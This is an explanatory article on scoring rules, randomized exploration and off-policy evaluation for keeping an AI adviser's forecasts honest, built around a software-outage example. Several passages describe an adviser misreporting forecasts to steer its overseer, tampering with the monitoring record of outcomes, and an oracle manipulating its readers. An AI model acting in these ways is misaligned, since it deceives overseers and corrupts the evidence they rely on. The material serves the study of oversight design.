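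A recommendation alone is enough in the outage case if the company trusts its monitoring, has counted the lost orders, and is content to rely on the adviser's knowledge. When an AI agent proposes a software patch, the people approving it need more than a recommendation if the harm might take months to appear, or if they want to know how dangerous the patch is before they decide.

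## How to reward honest forecasts for every action

An overseer who needs the whole table can still make honesty pay in every row. The overseer has to keep some chance of taking each action, and has to pay more for a forecast the less likely it was to test it. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, worked out the method for groups of traders, and it works the same way for a single adviser:

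1. Collect the table of forecasts.
2. Announce a decision rule with full support, meaning one that gives every action a probability above zero, whatever the forecasts. For the outages, suppose the overseer takes the best-looking action 97% of the time and otherwise holds a lottery in which all three actions have equal chances. The restart then has a probability of 0.98, and the rollback and the switch have 0.01 each.
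3. Draw an action with those probabilities and take it.
4. Observe the outcome.
5. Score the forecast for that action with the quadratic rule, and divide the score by the action's probability.

Statisticians call the last step inverse-probability weighting. Here it multiplies the score for a rollback or a switch by 100 and barely changes the score for a restart.

Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's test. If some questions are more likely to be graded than others, students will neglect the less likely ones. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark it receives by that chance. Each student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded every question.

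For an honest adviser, the sums in the outage example look like this.

| Action | Probability | Average score if taken | Average after weighting | Contribution to expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Rollback | 0.01 | 0.58 | 58 | 0.58 |
| Switch to backup site | 0.01 | 0.82 | 82 | 0.82 |

The expected total is 2.08 points whichever action the overseer favours. If the overseer remembers the unsaved orders and favours the rollback, the rollback's probability rises to 0.98 and the restart's falls to 0.01, but the last column stays the same.

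The adviser now loses points for a lie in any row. Reporting 0.05 for the restart instead of 0.80 is an error of 0.75, which loses 2 × 0.75² = 1.125 points. The false table the adviser used to steer the overseer to the backup site also gave 0.05 for the rollback, which loses another 0.845 points. At $100 a point, that table now loses the adviser $197, whereas it gained $14 when the overseer scored only the action taken and didn't weight the score.

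### Why it works, and why nothing less will do

Write π for the probability that the overseer takes some action. From that action's row, the adviser expects

π × (expected score ÷ π) = expected score.

The probabilities cancel, so adding up the rows gives the total score the adviser would expect if the overseer could take all three actions and score all three forecasts. The quadratic rule makes honesty the best report in each row, and a forecast in one row doesn't affect the expected score in another, so the honest table has a higher expected score than any other. The adviser's forecasts still influence which action the overseer takes, but the adviser no longer gains from that influence.

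To see why every action needs some chance of being taken, imagine two advisers who agree about the restart and the rollback but disagree about the switch. One believes it has a 0.10 chance of working and the other believes 0.20. Suppose the overseer would never switch after reading either of their honest tables. The overseer would then never see a switch succeed or fail, so an adviser's belief about the switch can't affect what it expects to earn from either table. For each table, the two advisers therefore expect to earn the same amount. A strictly proper scheme would have to make each adviser expect to earn more from its own honest table than from the other's, which is impossible if their expectations are identical. This is true for any scoring formula.

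Choosing at random is not enough without the weighting. If the overseer ran the 3% lottery but used unweighted scores, an adviser would expect 0.680 points for honest forecasts and 0.797 for the false table. Given the adviser's beliefs, the overseer would have to hold the lottery in about a fifth of outages before steering no longer raised the adviser's expected score. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that even if every action always has some chance of being chosen, an ordinary scoring rule applied to the action taken can't be relied on to elicit correct forecasts.

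The weighting also removes the last trader's incentive to lie in the solar and wind market. With full support and weighted scores, the trader earns an expected 2/9 of a point, instead of nothing, for honestly correcting the solar forecast, no matter which one the company is likely to build. Falsely claiming that wind has no chance of a profit now loses the trader 0.32 of a point.

### What the penalty does not cover

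The penalty for a lie depends only on how far the forecast is from the adviser's belief, not on how much the overseer loses. When the honest forecasts for two actions are close, a small lie can reverse their order. The adviser could make the rollback look best by reporting just under 0.75 for the restart and just over 0.75 for the rollback. This would lower its score by only 0.01 points, or $1 at $100 a point, while the company would lose $970 in expectation. An adviser that cares only about its score has no reason to do this. But if the adviser would also gain $15 from a rollback, the overseer would have to pay more than $1,455 a point to keep it honest.

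Raising the adviser's pay works against an outside interest like that one, although it didn't work when the overseer scored only the action taken. It also fails if the adviser can influence the record of what happened, because, as *Beyond Self-Resolution* shows, the gain from influencing the evaluation grows in proportion to the pay. An adviser that could make the monitoring system report a failed switch as a success, or a successful one as a failure, would profit more from doing so at $10,000 a point than at $100.

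### Choosing the probabilities after reading the table

Chen and colleagues point out that the overseer can read the forecasts before settling on a decision rule. The probabilities cancel whatever they are, so the overseer can choose any that give every action some chance. An overseer who sees a forecast of 0.10 for the backup site could cut the chance of a switch from 1% to 0.1% and multiply that forecast's score by 1,000 instead of 100. The overseer still has to fix the probabilities before drawing the action and use the same ones to weight the score.

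The adviser has to trust that every action will keep some chance of being chosen. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, make the same point about traders, who can't know the final probabilities while others are still trading. If the adviser suspects that the overseer will rule out any action that looks bad enough, it can make an action look that bad to keep its forecast from being tested. That suspicion would be reasonable. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* gives the example of a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two developers to keep the forecasts honest, and concludes that nobody would believe the manager's promise to do so.

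### An exception for a single adviser

With one adviser, a scheme can be strictly proper even though some reports rule an action out. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give an example in which the decision maker takes each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. An action with a reported chance of zero is never taken. The adviser's payment is

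2 × (sum of all the reported chances) − (sum of their squares)

after a success, and only the second part, with its minus sign, after a failure.

Suppose the adviser believes that the switch has a 0.10 chance of success but reports zero. The overseer will never switch, yet the adviser still loses an expected 0.01 points, because reporting zero reduces the points it earns if the restart or the rollback succeeds. The two-adviser argument doesn't apply here, since a report of 0.10 or 0.20 would give the switch some chance of being chosen.

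This exception is very narrow. Chen and colleagues prove that the tables that rule out an action are "nowhere dense", meaning they can't fill even a small region of the possible tables. Changing the zero to 0.001 is enough to bring the switch back. The honest adviser's expected score must also be flat at such a table, meaning that a tiny change in its belief about the excluded action barely changes the score. In the example, that score is the sum of the squared chances of success, and the square of a number is flat at zero.

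Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has much practical use, and the outage figures support them. Under the proportional rule, the overseer would roll back 44% of the time and switch 6% of the time. The expected loss would be $875 per outage, compared with $80 for the 3% lottery. The rule also fails in a market. In an example from Chen and Kash, the forecasts for two actions are already at the correct values of 0.80 and 0.70, but the next trader does best by moving both to 0.75, which leaves the decision maker with no useful information.

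### Other formulas with the same incentives

The weighted quadratic score is one member of a family. Chen and colleagues prove that a scheme with full support is strictly proper exactly when its score has the form

G − Σ(slope × probability) + slope(action, outcome) ÷ π(action).

G is any strictly convex function of the whole table, which means that its value at a blend of two different tables is always below the matching average of its values at those tables. The slope at an entry is how fast G rises as that entry increases, and the sum runs over every entry in the table. An honest adviser's expected reward is exactly G. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the single-adviser version from a broader theorem and show that it still holds when the adviser's beliefs are restricted to a limited set, such as tables in whole percentages.

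If G is the sum of the squares of every probability in the table, each slope is twice the probability, and the formula becomes

score = 2p(action, outcome) ÷ π(action) − (sum of the squares of the whole table).

An honest adviser again expects 2.08 points in the outage example, and each lie lowers that expectation by as much as before, but the individual scores are quite different. The adviser loses 0.45 points when a restart works and offsets this by winning up to 178 points when the overseer tests another action. It can never lose more than three points, one for each action. Under the weighted quadratic score, it loses 62 points if the overseer draws the switch and the switch works.

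The two formulas differ by what Wang and Pfeiffer call a lottery, in effect a side bet on which action the overseer will take. The bet costs an amount I and returns I ÷ π if the overseer takes the action bet on, so its average profit is zero and it doesn't change the incentives. Wang and Pfeiffer use such bets to design contracts on which traders can never lose more than they paid, though the organiser's potential losses then have no limit.

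An overseer can also make the rewards steadier with side bets. Every forecast implies an average score, which is the sum of its squared probabilities, or 0.68 for an honest forecast about the restart. The overseer gives the adviser the implied averages for all three rows as a lump sum, then adds the actual score minus the implied average, divided by the action's probability. An honest adviser then receives 2.32 points when a restart works and 1.10 when it fails.

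### Scoring only the lottery rounds

There is a simpler scheme in which the overseer pays for forecasts only when the lottery chose the action. Suppose the overseer holds a lottery with probability ε among K actions. Each action comes up in the lottery with probability ε/K, so the overseer multiplies its score by K/ε. The adviser expects

(ε/K) × (K/ε) × expected score = expected score

from each row, and the total is the same as before. With a 3% lottery over three actions, the multiplier is 100 for every action, and the adviser earns nothing in the other 97% of outages.

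The advantage is that the overseer needs to know only the lottery's odds. In the other outages, the engineers on call can use their own judgement, and nobody has to work out how likely they were to choose a restart, as they would if every round were weighted. Boeken and colleagues note that an overseer who doesn't know the probabilities would need an unbiased way to estimate the weights, and that it is unclear whether one exists.

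The disadvantage is that the payments are noisier. The table below compares the schemes for an honest adviser, who expects 2.08 points per outage under each. The standard deviation measures how far payments typically are from that average.

| Scheme | Lowest payment | Highest payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted quadratic score, every round | −62 | 98 | 11.6 |
| Lottery rounds only | −62 | 98 | 14.2 |
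| Squares of the whole table | −1.7 | 178 | 20.6 |
| Weighted score with steadying side bets | −142 | 26 | 6.1 |

Scoring only the lottery rounds raises the variance, the square of the standard deviation, from 134 to 202. The adviser's average pay therefore takes about 50% more outages to settle as closely. All of the increase comes from the restart, which the overseer now scores in 1% of outages with a weight of 100, instead of in 98% with a weight close to one. With K actions, if their scores are about the same size and the lottery is rare, the variance rises by a factor of roughly K/(K − 1). That means it doubles with two actions and grows by about a ninth with ten.

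Under any of these schemes, testing an action less often makes the payments larger and more erratic. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* proves that the decision maker's largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability of choosing an action approaches zero.

Boeken and colleagues offer another method for an overseer who doesn't know the probabilities, one that uses no weights. The adviser gives one table of forecasts for a batch of outages, and the overseer compares each forecast with the share of times that action succeeded. The penalty is the squared difference, minus an estimate of how much of it is due to chance. On average this leaves only the forecast's own error, so an honest and accurate adviser expects a penalty of zero for every action and can't gain by steering the overseer towards a predictable one. The method needs at least two results for each action. It also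 counts each action in proportion to how often the overseer takes it, so a lie about an action with a 1% chance of being taken carries only 1% of the full penalty.

### Answers that nobody reads

Scoring only the lottery rounds resembles an earlier AI safety proposal. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They worry that its answers could still affect the world. The oracle might manipulate its readers into giving it more control, or make a prediction that comes true because people believe it.

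A "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. With some small probability, the system hides the answer, and an automated process waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and people then read the answer. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

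Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 with the prediction hidden would make 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones, because publication changed the profits.

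The counterfactual oracle hides the answer so that a forecast cannot change the outcome it describes. This does not help when nobody observes the outcome because the overseer took a different action, which is the problem the lottery solves. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

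An overseer might need both. Suppose a pessimistic forecast for the rollback leads the engineers to call in extra help, which makes the rollback more likely to work. The forecast has then changed the action's result, and weighting can't correct for that. But a lottery with fixed odds doesn't depend on the forecasts, so the overseer can hold it before anyone opens the table, and keep the table closed until the result is in. The adviser would then have reason to forecast how each action turns out when the engineers haven't seen its advice. The overseer also mustn't get the same advice elsewhere in those rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people put a hidden question to a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

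*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which answers go unread only inside the model the system uses for planning. People could then read every real answer, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model represents a world in which no one reads the answers.

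## How many tests it takes to check a forecast

An honest forecast can still be wrong, and only the results of rollbacks can show whether the adviser's 0.70 is right.

The number of rollbacks needed depends on how precise an answer the overseer wants. The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the truth. For the share of successes in m tests of an action that works with probability p, it is

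√(p × (1 − p) ÷ m).

For a rollback, p × (1 − p) is 0.21, so a standard error of 0.05 requires 0.21 ÷ 0.05² = 84 rollbacks, at an expected loss of $1,000 each. The observed share then falls within 0.10 of the true chance about 95% of the time. If the overseer rolls back in 1% of outages, getting 84 rollbacks takes about 8,400 outages. Halving the standard error to 0.025 requires four times as many rollbacks.

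### Three estimators

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data gathered under another. Here the data come from a rule that nearly always restarts, and the overseer wants to know how often service would return if the rule were always to roll back. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) compare three standard estimators in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*.

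In the formulas below, the result r of an outage is 1 if service returned within the hour and 0 if it did not. The weight w is the new rule's probability of choosing the action that was taken, divided by the old rule's probability of choosing it. For "always roll back", w is 100 after a rollback and 0 after anything else.

The inverse-probability estimator is

average of w × r

over all the recorded outages. It applies the scoring scheme's weighting to results, so each successful rollback counts 100 times. The estimator is correct on average as long as the overseer knows the probabilities and the old rule gave some chance to every action the new one would take. It assumes nothing about why rollbacks succeed or fail.

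The direct method fits a model of outcomes to the records and uses it to predict what the new rule would have achieved in each outage:

average of m(new),

where m(new) is the model's prediction for the action the new rule would take. This method needs no probabilities, and it gives an answer even for an action that nobody has ever taken. But the answer is only as good as the model, and more records won't correct a model of the wrong form.

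The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

average of m(new) + w × (r − m(taken)),

where m(taken) is the prediction for the action the overseer actually took. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted results to correct it. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the probabilities or the model is right. An overseer who runs the lottery knows the probabilities, so a bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

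The adviser's own forecasts can serve as the model, because the adviser gave them before anyone saw the results. The second part of the formula then estimates the forecasts' average error, which is what the overseer wants to know.

### Counting the outages

If all outages are alike, the direct method's model is the share of rollbacks that worked. The table compares the direct method with the plain inverse-probability estimator, for a standard error of 0.05 and the 3% lottery.

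| Action | Chance of being taken | Tests needed | Outages needed, using the share of successes | Outages needed, using plain weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.98 | 64 | 65 | 71 |
| Rollback | 0.01 | 84 | 8,400 | 27,800 |
| Switch to backup site | 0.01 | 36 | 3,600 | 4,000 |

Weighting does so badly for the rollback because its estimate depends on how many rollbacks happen to take place. If the lottery produces 93 rollbacks in 8,400 outages instead of the expected 84, and 65 of them work, the share of successes is 65 ÷ 93, or 0.70. The weighted estimate is 65 × 100 ÷ 8,400, or 0.77, because it in effect divides by the expected 84 rollbacks instead of the actual 93.

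Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014) separate these two kinds of luck in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*. For an action with probability π and average result r, the luck in the results contributes V₁ = (variance of a result) ÷ π, and the luck in which actions come up contributes V₂ = r² ÷ π − r². For the rollback, V₁ is 0.21 ÷ 0.01 = 21 and V₂ is 0.49 ÷ 0.01 − 0.49 = 48.5. After n outages, plain weighting has a mean squared error of (V₁ + V₂) ÷ n, while the share of successes has an error of about V₁ ÷ n once n is large. Reaching a mean squared error of 0.05² therefore takes 27,800 outages with plain weighting and about 8,400 with the share of successes.

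Li and colleagues also show that the share of successes is itself a weighted estimate. It divides by how often the overseer actually rolled back instead of by the probability the overseer set. This gives a better estimate, even though the probability the overseer set is the true one.

The V₂ term also depends on whether the overseer estimates the chance that a rollback works or the chance that it fails, which is an arbitrary choice because the two add up to one. With plain weighting, the overseer needs 27,800 outages to estimate the chance of success but only about 12,000 to estimate the chance of failure. The doubly robust estimator largely removes this problem by subtracting a prediction from each result before weighting it. It needs 8,400 outages if the prediction is the honest forecast of 0.70. If the prediction is a false forecast of 0.40, it needs about 12,000 and still gives the right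 answer on average, so a lying adviser can delay being caught but can't prevent it.

### The limit on any estimator

A cleverer formula can't reduce these numbers indefinitely. Wang and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound, which is a limit on how small an error any estimator can guarantee in the worst case. If no situation ever occurs twice and n is large enough, the mean squared error is at least

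(average of w²σ² + average of w²R²) ÷ 700n.

Here σ² is the maximum variance in a result due to chance in a given situation, and R is the highest average result an action could have. The averages are taken over the decisions recorded under the old rule. The error of plain weighting is at most the same expression without the 700, so no estimator can beat weighting by more than a constant factor in every case.

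For the rule "always roll back", w is 1 ÷ π with probability π and zero otherwise, so the average of w² is 1 ÷ π. Halving the chance of a rollback doubles this average, so the overseer needs twice as many outages for the same precision. The result is useful for this relationship, but the 700 makes the bound too loose to give a sample size. After 27,800 outages, the bound shows only that the typical error is at least about 0.0025, a twentieth of what plain weighting achieves.

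The number of tests needed is different when situations repeat. Suppose all outages come from ten equally common faults, and a rollback always fixes seven of them and never fixes the other three. An overseer who can recognise the faults needs to see one rollback on each, which takes about 29 rollbacks on average. The overseer then knows that the overall chance of a rollback fixing an outage is exactly 0.70. Li and colleagues show that plain weighting can be worse than simple averages by an arbitrarily large factor in such cases, because V₂ can be large even when the results depend very little on luck.

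Now suppose every outage has a fault nobody has seen before. The fault may still fully determine whether a rollback works, but the overseer can't use that, because no result carries over to the next outage. It is back to needing 84 rollbacks. Wang and colleagues build their proof on a similar case, in which each situation has a fixed result, drawn at random in advance. An overseer that meets each situation only once can't distinguish a fixed result from a lucky one, which is why the R² term remains in the bound even when σ² is zero. Wang and colleagues think most practical problems are closer to this case, because a detailed description of a situation rarely recurs exactly.

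A trustworthy model of outcomes can make up for the lack of repetition by showing which faults are alike. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) make the same distinction in their review of later theory, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. Weighting is the best one can do with many situations and no assumptions about outcomes, but an accurate model can remove much of the error, even when the overseer only wants to evaluate the rule it already follows.

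The 84 rollbacks also check only an average. An adviser that forecast 0.70 for all ten faults would pass the test, even though each forecast would be wrong. Checking each fault separately could take 84 rollbacks per fault if chance affects the results for each one as much, which would require 84,000 outages.

### Effective sample size

An overseer who already has records can work out how much they are worth for a new rule. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use the standard measure, effective sample size:

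(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. For the rule "always roll back", 8,400 outages with 84 rollbacks have an effective sample size of 84. It rises to 333 for a rule that rolls back half the time and otherwise restarts, and to about 4,600 for one that rolls back 10% of the time. Evidence from exploration is therefore much more useful for evaluating a small change in the decision rule than for checking the forecast for a single rare action.

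The effective sample size can look adequate even when the records contain no evidence about one type of outage. Suppose that 1% of outages are storage failures, and that the overseer rolls back in only one in 10,000 of those, compared with 1% of other outages. A run of 8,400 outages would include about 84 storage failures, with less than a 1% chance of a rollback in any of them. The effective sample size for "always roll back" would still be about 83, because a rollback in a storage failure, which would have a weight of 10,000, would almost certainly not appear in the records.

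With enough data those weights do appear, and they add a lot of error. Ordinary outages contribute 0.99 × 100 = 99 to the average squared weight and storage failures contribute 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so storage failures cause about half the error even though they are only one outage in a hundred.

Wang and colleagues designed an estimator called SWITCH for this problem. It uses weighted results where the weight is below a threshold and the model's predictions where it is above. With a threshold of 1,000, the model would predict how rollbacks do in storage failures, and real results would cover everything else. Even if the model were completely wrong about storage failures, it could shift the overall estimate by no more than 0.01, which is a small price for halving the variance. To set the threshold, they add the estimated variance to the largest squared bias the model could cause and choose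 the threshold with the lowest total. In tests on ten data sets, the version of SWITCH that uses the doubly robust estimator below the threshold did better than all the methods they compared it with. (Capping large weights also accepts some bias in return for less variance.)

SWITCH doesn't help an overseer check the forecast for storage failures in particular, because its estimate for them comes entirely from the model.

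### Tests that depend on earlier results

The scoring scheme lets the overseer change an action's probability from one outage to the next, so the overseer may be tempted to test an action less after it has done badly. Doing this distorts the evidence, though it doesn't affect the adviser's incentives.

An overseer who tries a rollback a second time only if the first one worked will, on average, underestimate its chance of success. If the true chance is 0.70, the first rollback fails with probability 0.30, and the recorded share of successes stays at zero. If it works, the overseer tries again, and the expected share after both attempts is (1 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.85. The average recorded share is therefore 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.60. It is too low because a first failure ends the testing, leaving no later results to correct it.

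In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) found the same bias in a larger simulation. A learning algorithm chose among five treatments for 1,000 people of five types, and the researchers used its records to estimate how well one of the treatments would do if everyone got it. The direct method gave estimates that were much too low. The doubly robust estimator was right on average but very erratic, because the algorithm had nearly stopped giving the treatment to the types it suited badly, even though they made up only 40% of the people.

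Their remedy is to give an observation less influence if its treatment was unlikely at the time. For the rule "always roll back", each outage would count in proportion to the probability of a rollback at that point, or to the square root of that probability. The square-root version reduces the variance less but can give valid confidence intervals. The intervals are valid only if the probability falls more slowly than one over the square root of the number of decisions, and the long-run behaviour of the decision rule doesn't depend too much on early luck. An overseer who began by always rolling back, then cut the probability in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outages, would reach 1% at the 10,000th outage, which is slightly too fast to meet the first condition.

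### Thousands of actions

The outage example has three actions, but an AI agent might choose among 10,000 possible patches. If the overseer spread a 3% lottery evenly over them, each patch would come up about once in 333,000 decisions, and testing every patch 84 times would take about 28 million decisions. Li and colleagues show that with K actions and no more than √K records (100 records for 10,000 patches), the worst-case error of every estimator is a fixed fraction of the whole range of possible results.

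Recent methods avoid this problem by assuming that actions have something in common. One approach, which *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) traces to work by Saito and Joachims in 2022, pools similar actions and weights each result by the probability of the action's features instead of the action itself. If the 10,000 patches fall into 20 equally common types, each type comes up in 0.15% of decisions, and 84 tests of each type take 56,000 decisions instead of 28 million. The estimate is reliable for individual patches only if patches of the same type work about equally well. Otherwise, it describes the average patch of that type and can miss a dangerous one.

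Someone has to decide which actions count as similar. In *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025) learn this from the records, choosing the grouping that minimises the estimator's expected error. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives on one synthetic and one real data set.

Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, choose among actions that nobody has taken. They describe each action by its features, such as the characters, title position and title size of a video thumbnail. If the records cover every value of every feature, and the effects of the features add up, the value of a new combination can be estimated from the records of old ones.

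The assumption that effects add up is a strong one. Suppose service comes back by itself 10% of the time, a restart raises that to 80% and a rollback raises it to 70%. If the two improvements added up, doing both would have a 140% chance of success. Kishimoto and colleagues allow chosen features to interact, but only if the records include every combination of those features. The overseer would therefore have to test a restart and a rollback together, which is the exploration the method was meant to avoid. In their simulations with 243 actions, the decision rules learned this way got steadily worse as the omitted interactions grew stronger. A hybrid that relied more on the doubly robust estimator held up better, mainly because it did well on the actions already in the records.

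Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, models the actions as sharing a few hidden factors, so results for one action give information about the others. The loss from choosing by the fitted model shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, even if the old rule never took some of the actions. This guarantee holds on average over problems that fit the assumed structure. It doesn't conflict with the bound of Wang and colleagues, which concerns the worst case.

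Evidence can also come from somebody else's exploration. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) combines records from similar settings, so a company that never switches to its backup site could learn from companies that do. At least one company in the group must have tried switching, and the switch must work similarly for all of them.

### Language-model outputs

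When the action is a piece of text, almost every action is new. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the old model, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or more than 17,000. Yin and colleagues describe the same problem for any long series of decisions, where the variance of weighted estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

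Landesberg and Narayan tested weighting on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a language-model system. The effective sample size was initially below 1% of the records. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Smoothing had evened out the weights without adding any evidence. For systems that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the recorded responses were typical of what the new system would write.

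They had much more success by generating new responses and having a cheap AI judge score them, after calibrating the judge against a small set of expensive labels. This ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The method assumes that the calibration still holds for each new system, which they test with a few additional expensive labels. The calibration failed this test for a deliberately unhelpful system, which the judge overrated by 0.31 on average. The expensive labels came from a stronger language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would match people's ratings.

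This approach works because anyone can generate a response and read it without acting on it. A judge can also read a proposed software patch, but the overseer won't see whether service returns unless someone deploys the patch.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, keep the old responses but compare them by meaning. They convert each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar responses lie close together. They then reweight the old, human-labelled responses to resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible, and use the labels to correct an AI judge. In one test on human preferences between chatbots, their method estimated GPT-4's win rate with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.41 for weighting alone.

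Their proof assumes that the labelled responses cover every region of meaning the new model uses, and that the judge makes similar errors on similar responses. The second assumption is doubtful for text that a computer will execute, because changing one character can turn a working command into a destructive one. The guarantee can also require many labels. The part of the error that depends on the labels shrinks in proportion to n to the power −1/d, where n is the number of labels and d is the number of dimensions in which the responses actually vary. Halving it takes four times as many labels if d is 2, but 1,024 times as many if d is 10.

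Other researchers fill the gaps with predictions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) replaces weighting with a learned simulator. *APRIL* (2025) uses language models to estimate the results of actions not taken and adds these estimates to the direct method's data, which helps most when the old and new rules choose very different actions. An overseer can't check an adviser's forecasts against that adviser's own predictions, because the two would agree whether or not the forecasts were right. Predictions from a similar model may contain the same mistakes.

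### Choosing where to test

If the records contain no rollbacks, more records of the same kind won't help. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, address this by adding a limited number of deliberate tests to existing records. They choose the tests that most reduce the average squared weight for the new rule being evaluated. This directs testing to situations that the rule would often meet but the records rarely cover. After each batch, they update their estimates and choose again.

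The method allows for cases where an auditor can't start a test in the situation of interest. For example, a test of how a self-driving car behaves in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre has to begin with the drive leading up to it. In two simulated environments and a study based on real driving records, its estimates were more accurate than those from the records alone or from other ways of choosing tests.

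The overseer could roll back in 84 randomly chosen outages out of the next few hundred instead of waiting for 8,400. This would give the same precision much sooner, but it would still require 84 rollbacks.

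## How to set the exploration probability and add up the cost

The expected loss from exploration in a single decision is the sum of each action's exploration probability times its gap. At 1% each for the rollback and the switch, the expected loss was $80 per outage, $70 of it from the switch. The overseer can save money without making the adviser's payments noisier by testing the switch less and the rollback more. If the scores for the two actions vary about equally, the cheapest way to do this is to make each probability inversely proportional to the square root of the action's gap. Rolling back in 1.82% of outages and switching in 0.69% gives the same noise as 1% each, for about $66 per outage.

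### The floor set by a payment cap

The overseer can cut the incentive cost by testing less and paying more, but only up to the largest payment it can make. Call that B, and let M be the most an unweighted score can be worth. Dividing a score by the action's probability must not push it above B, so every action needs a probability of at least

M ÷ B.

The highest quadratic score is one point. At $1 a point with a $20 cap, each action needs a probability of at least 5%. At 5%, exploration costs 0.05 × $8,000 = $400 per outage. With K actions, the minimum probabilities add up to K × M ÷ B, where M is the highest score in dollars and B is the cap. This total can't exceed 1, so the scheme can't work if the cap is below K × M.

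Chen and colleagues calculate the floors from the forecasts the decision maker actually receives. A forecast of 0.70 for the rollback can score at most 0.82 points, so the rollback's floor is 4.1%. A forecast of 0.10 for the switch can score at most 0.98 points, so the switch's floor is 4.9%. The cost is then $384. The overseer gives the remaining probability to the action it prefers.

In a market, the decision maker also pays only for improvement on a starting forecast. If the starting forecast is 0.50, which scores half a point whatever happens, an adviser can earn at most another half point. This lowers the floor to 2.5% and the cost to $200. But the adviser can lose as much as $60, up from $20.

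A cap of $20 doesn't buy much honesty either, since at $1 a point a misstatement of 0.05 costs the adviser only half a cent. If the adviser would gain g dollars from a misstatement of size d, the overseer has to pay at least g ÷ 2d² a point, and with a cap of B the incentive cost is at least

(g ÷ 2d²B) × (sum of the gaps).

A rate of $2,000 a point outweighs a $10 gain from a misstatement of 0.05. With a cap of $200,000, that rate requires testing each action 1% of the time, which costs $80 per outage. Doubling the cap halves that cost, while guarding against misstatements half as large quadruples it.

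Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could carry the risk of the large payments. An insurer collects a small amount each time the overseer takes a likely action and covers the payment when the random draw selects a rare one. The decision maker's worst loss is then predictable even when the probabilities are very small.

### When the adviser dislikes risk

Chen and colleagues argue that, for small rewards, we can assume the adviser cares only about its average payment. That assumption is less safe here because a scheme that rarely tests has to offer large rewards.

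A cautious adviser will hedge by moving its forecast towards 0.50, which makes its payment safer because the quadratic rule gives a forecast of 0.50 the same score whether the action succeeds or fails. Suppose an adviser is barely willing to accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $49, and its caution doesn't depend on how much money it already has. It believes that a rollback has a 0.70 chance of working, and the overseer pays it $1 per point.

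| Multiplier on the score | Forecast that suits the adviser best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |

At a multiplier of 100, the same adviser would report 0.67 for the restart and 0.24 for the switch. The actions would still rank in the same order, so the overseer would still restart. But the expected cost of switching would appear to be $7,600 instead of the true $9,000, which matters if the overseer wants to add its own costs to the table.

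The overseer can avoid the problem by paying with chances of winning a fixed prize. When the lottery selects an action, the adviser wins the prize with probability (1 + score) ÷ 2 and otherwise gets nothing. Because there are only two possible results, any adviser that wants the prize does best by maximizing its chance of winning, which rises linearly with its expected score. This method needs a higher floor on the exploration probability because the adviser can no longer lose money. A $20 prize gives an average stake of $1 a point only if each action has a 10% chance of being tested, which costs $800 per outage.

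An AI system trained to maximise average reward ought to be indifferent to risk, but training doesn't guarantee that it will be.

### One decision in a thousand

A post on the forum LessWrong, *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, is among the most extreme proposals for rare tests with large stakes. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what taking it would indicate as well as what it would cause.) The decision maker opens a market on each option. 0.1% of the time, it picks an option at random, ignoring the prices, and the bets on that option count. The other 99.9% of the time, it cancels every bet and uses the prices however it likes.

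For the outages, a 0.1% lottery among the three actions would cost only $2.67 per outage. The multiplier on the scores would be 3,000.

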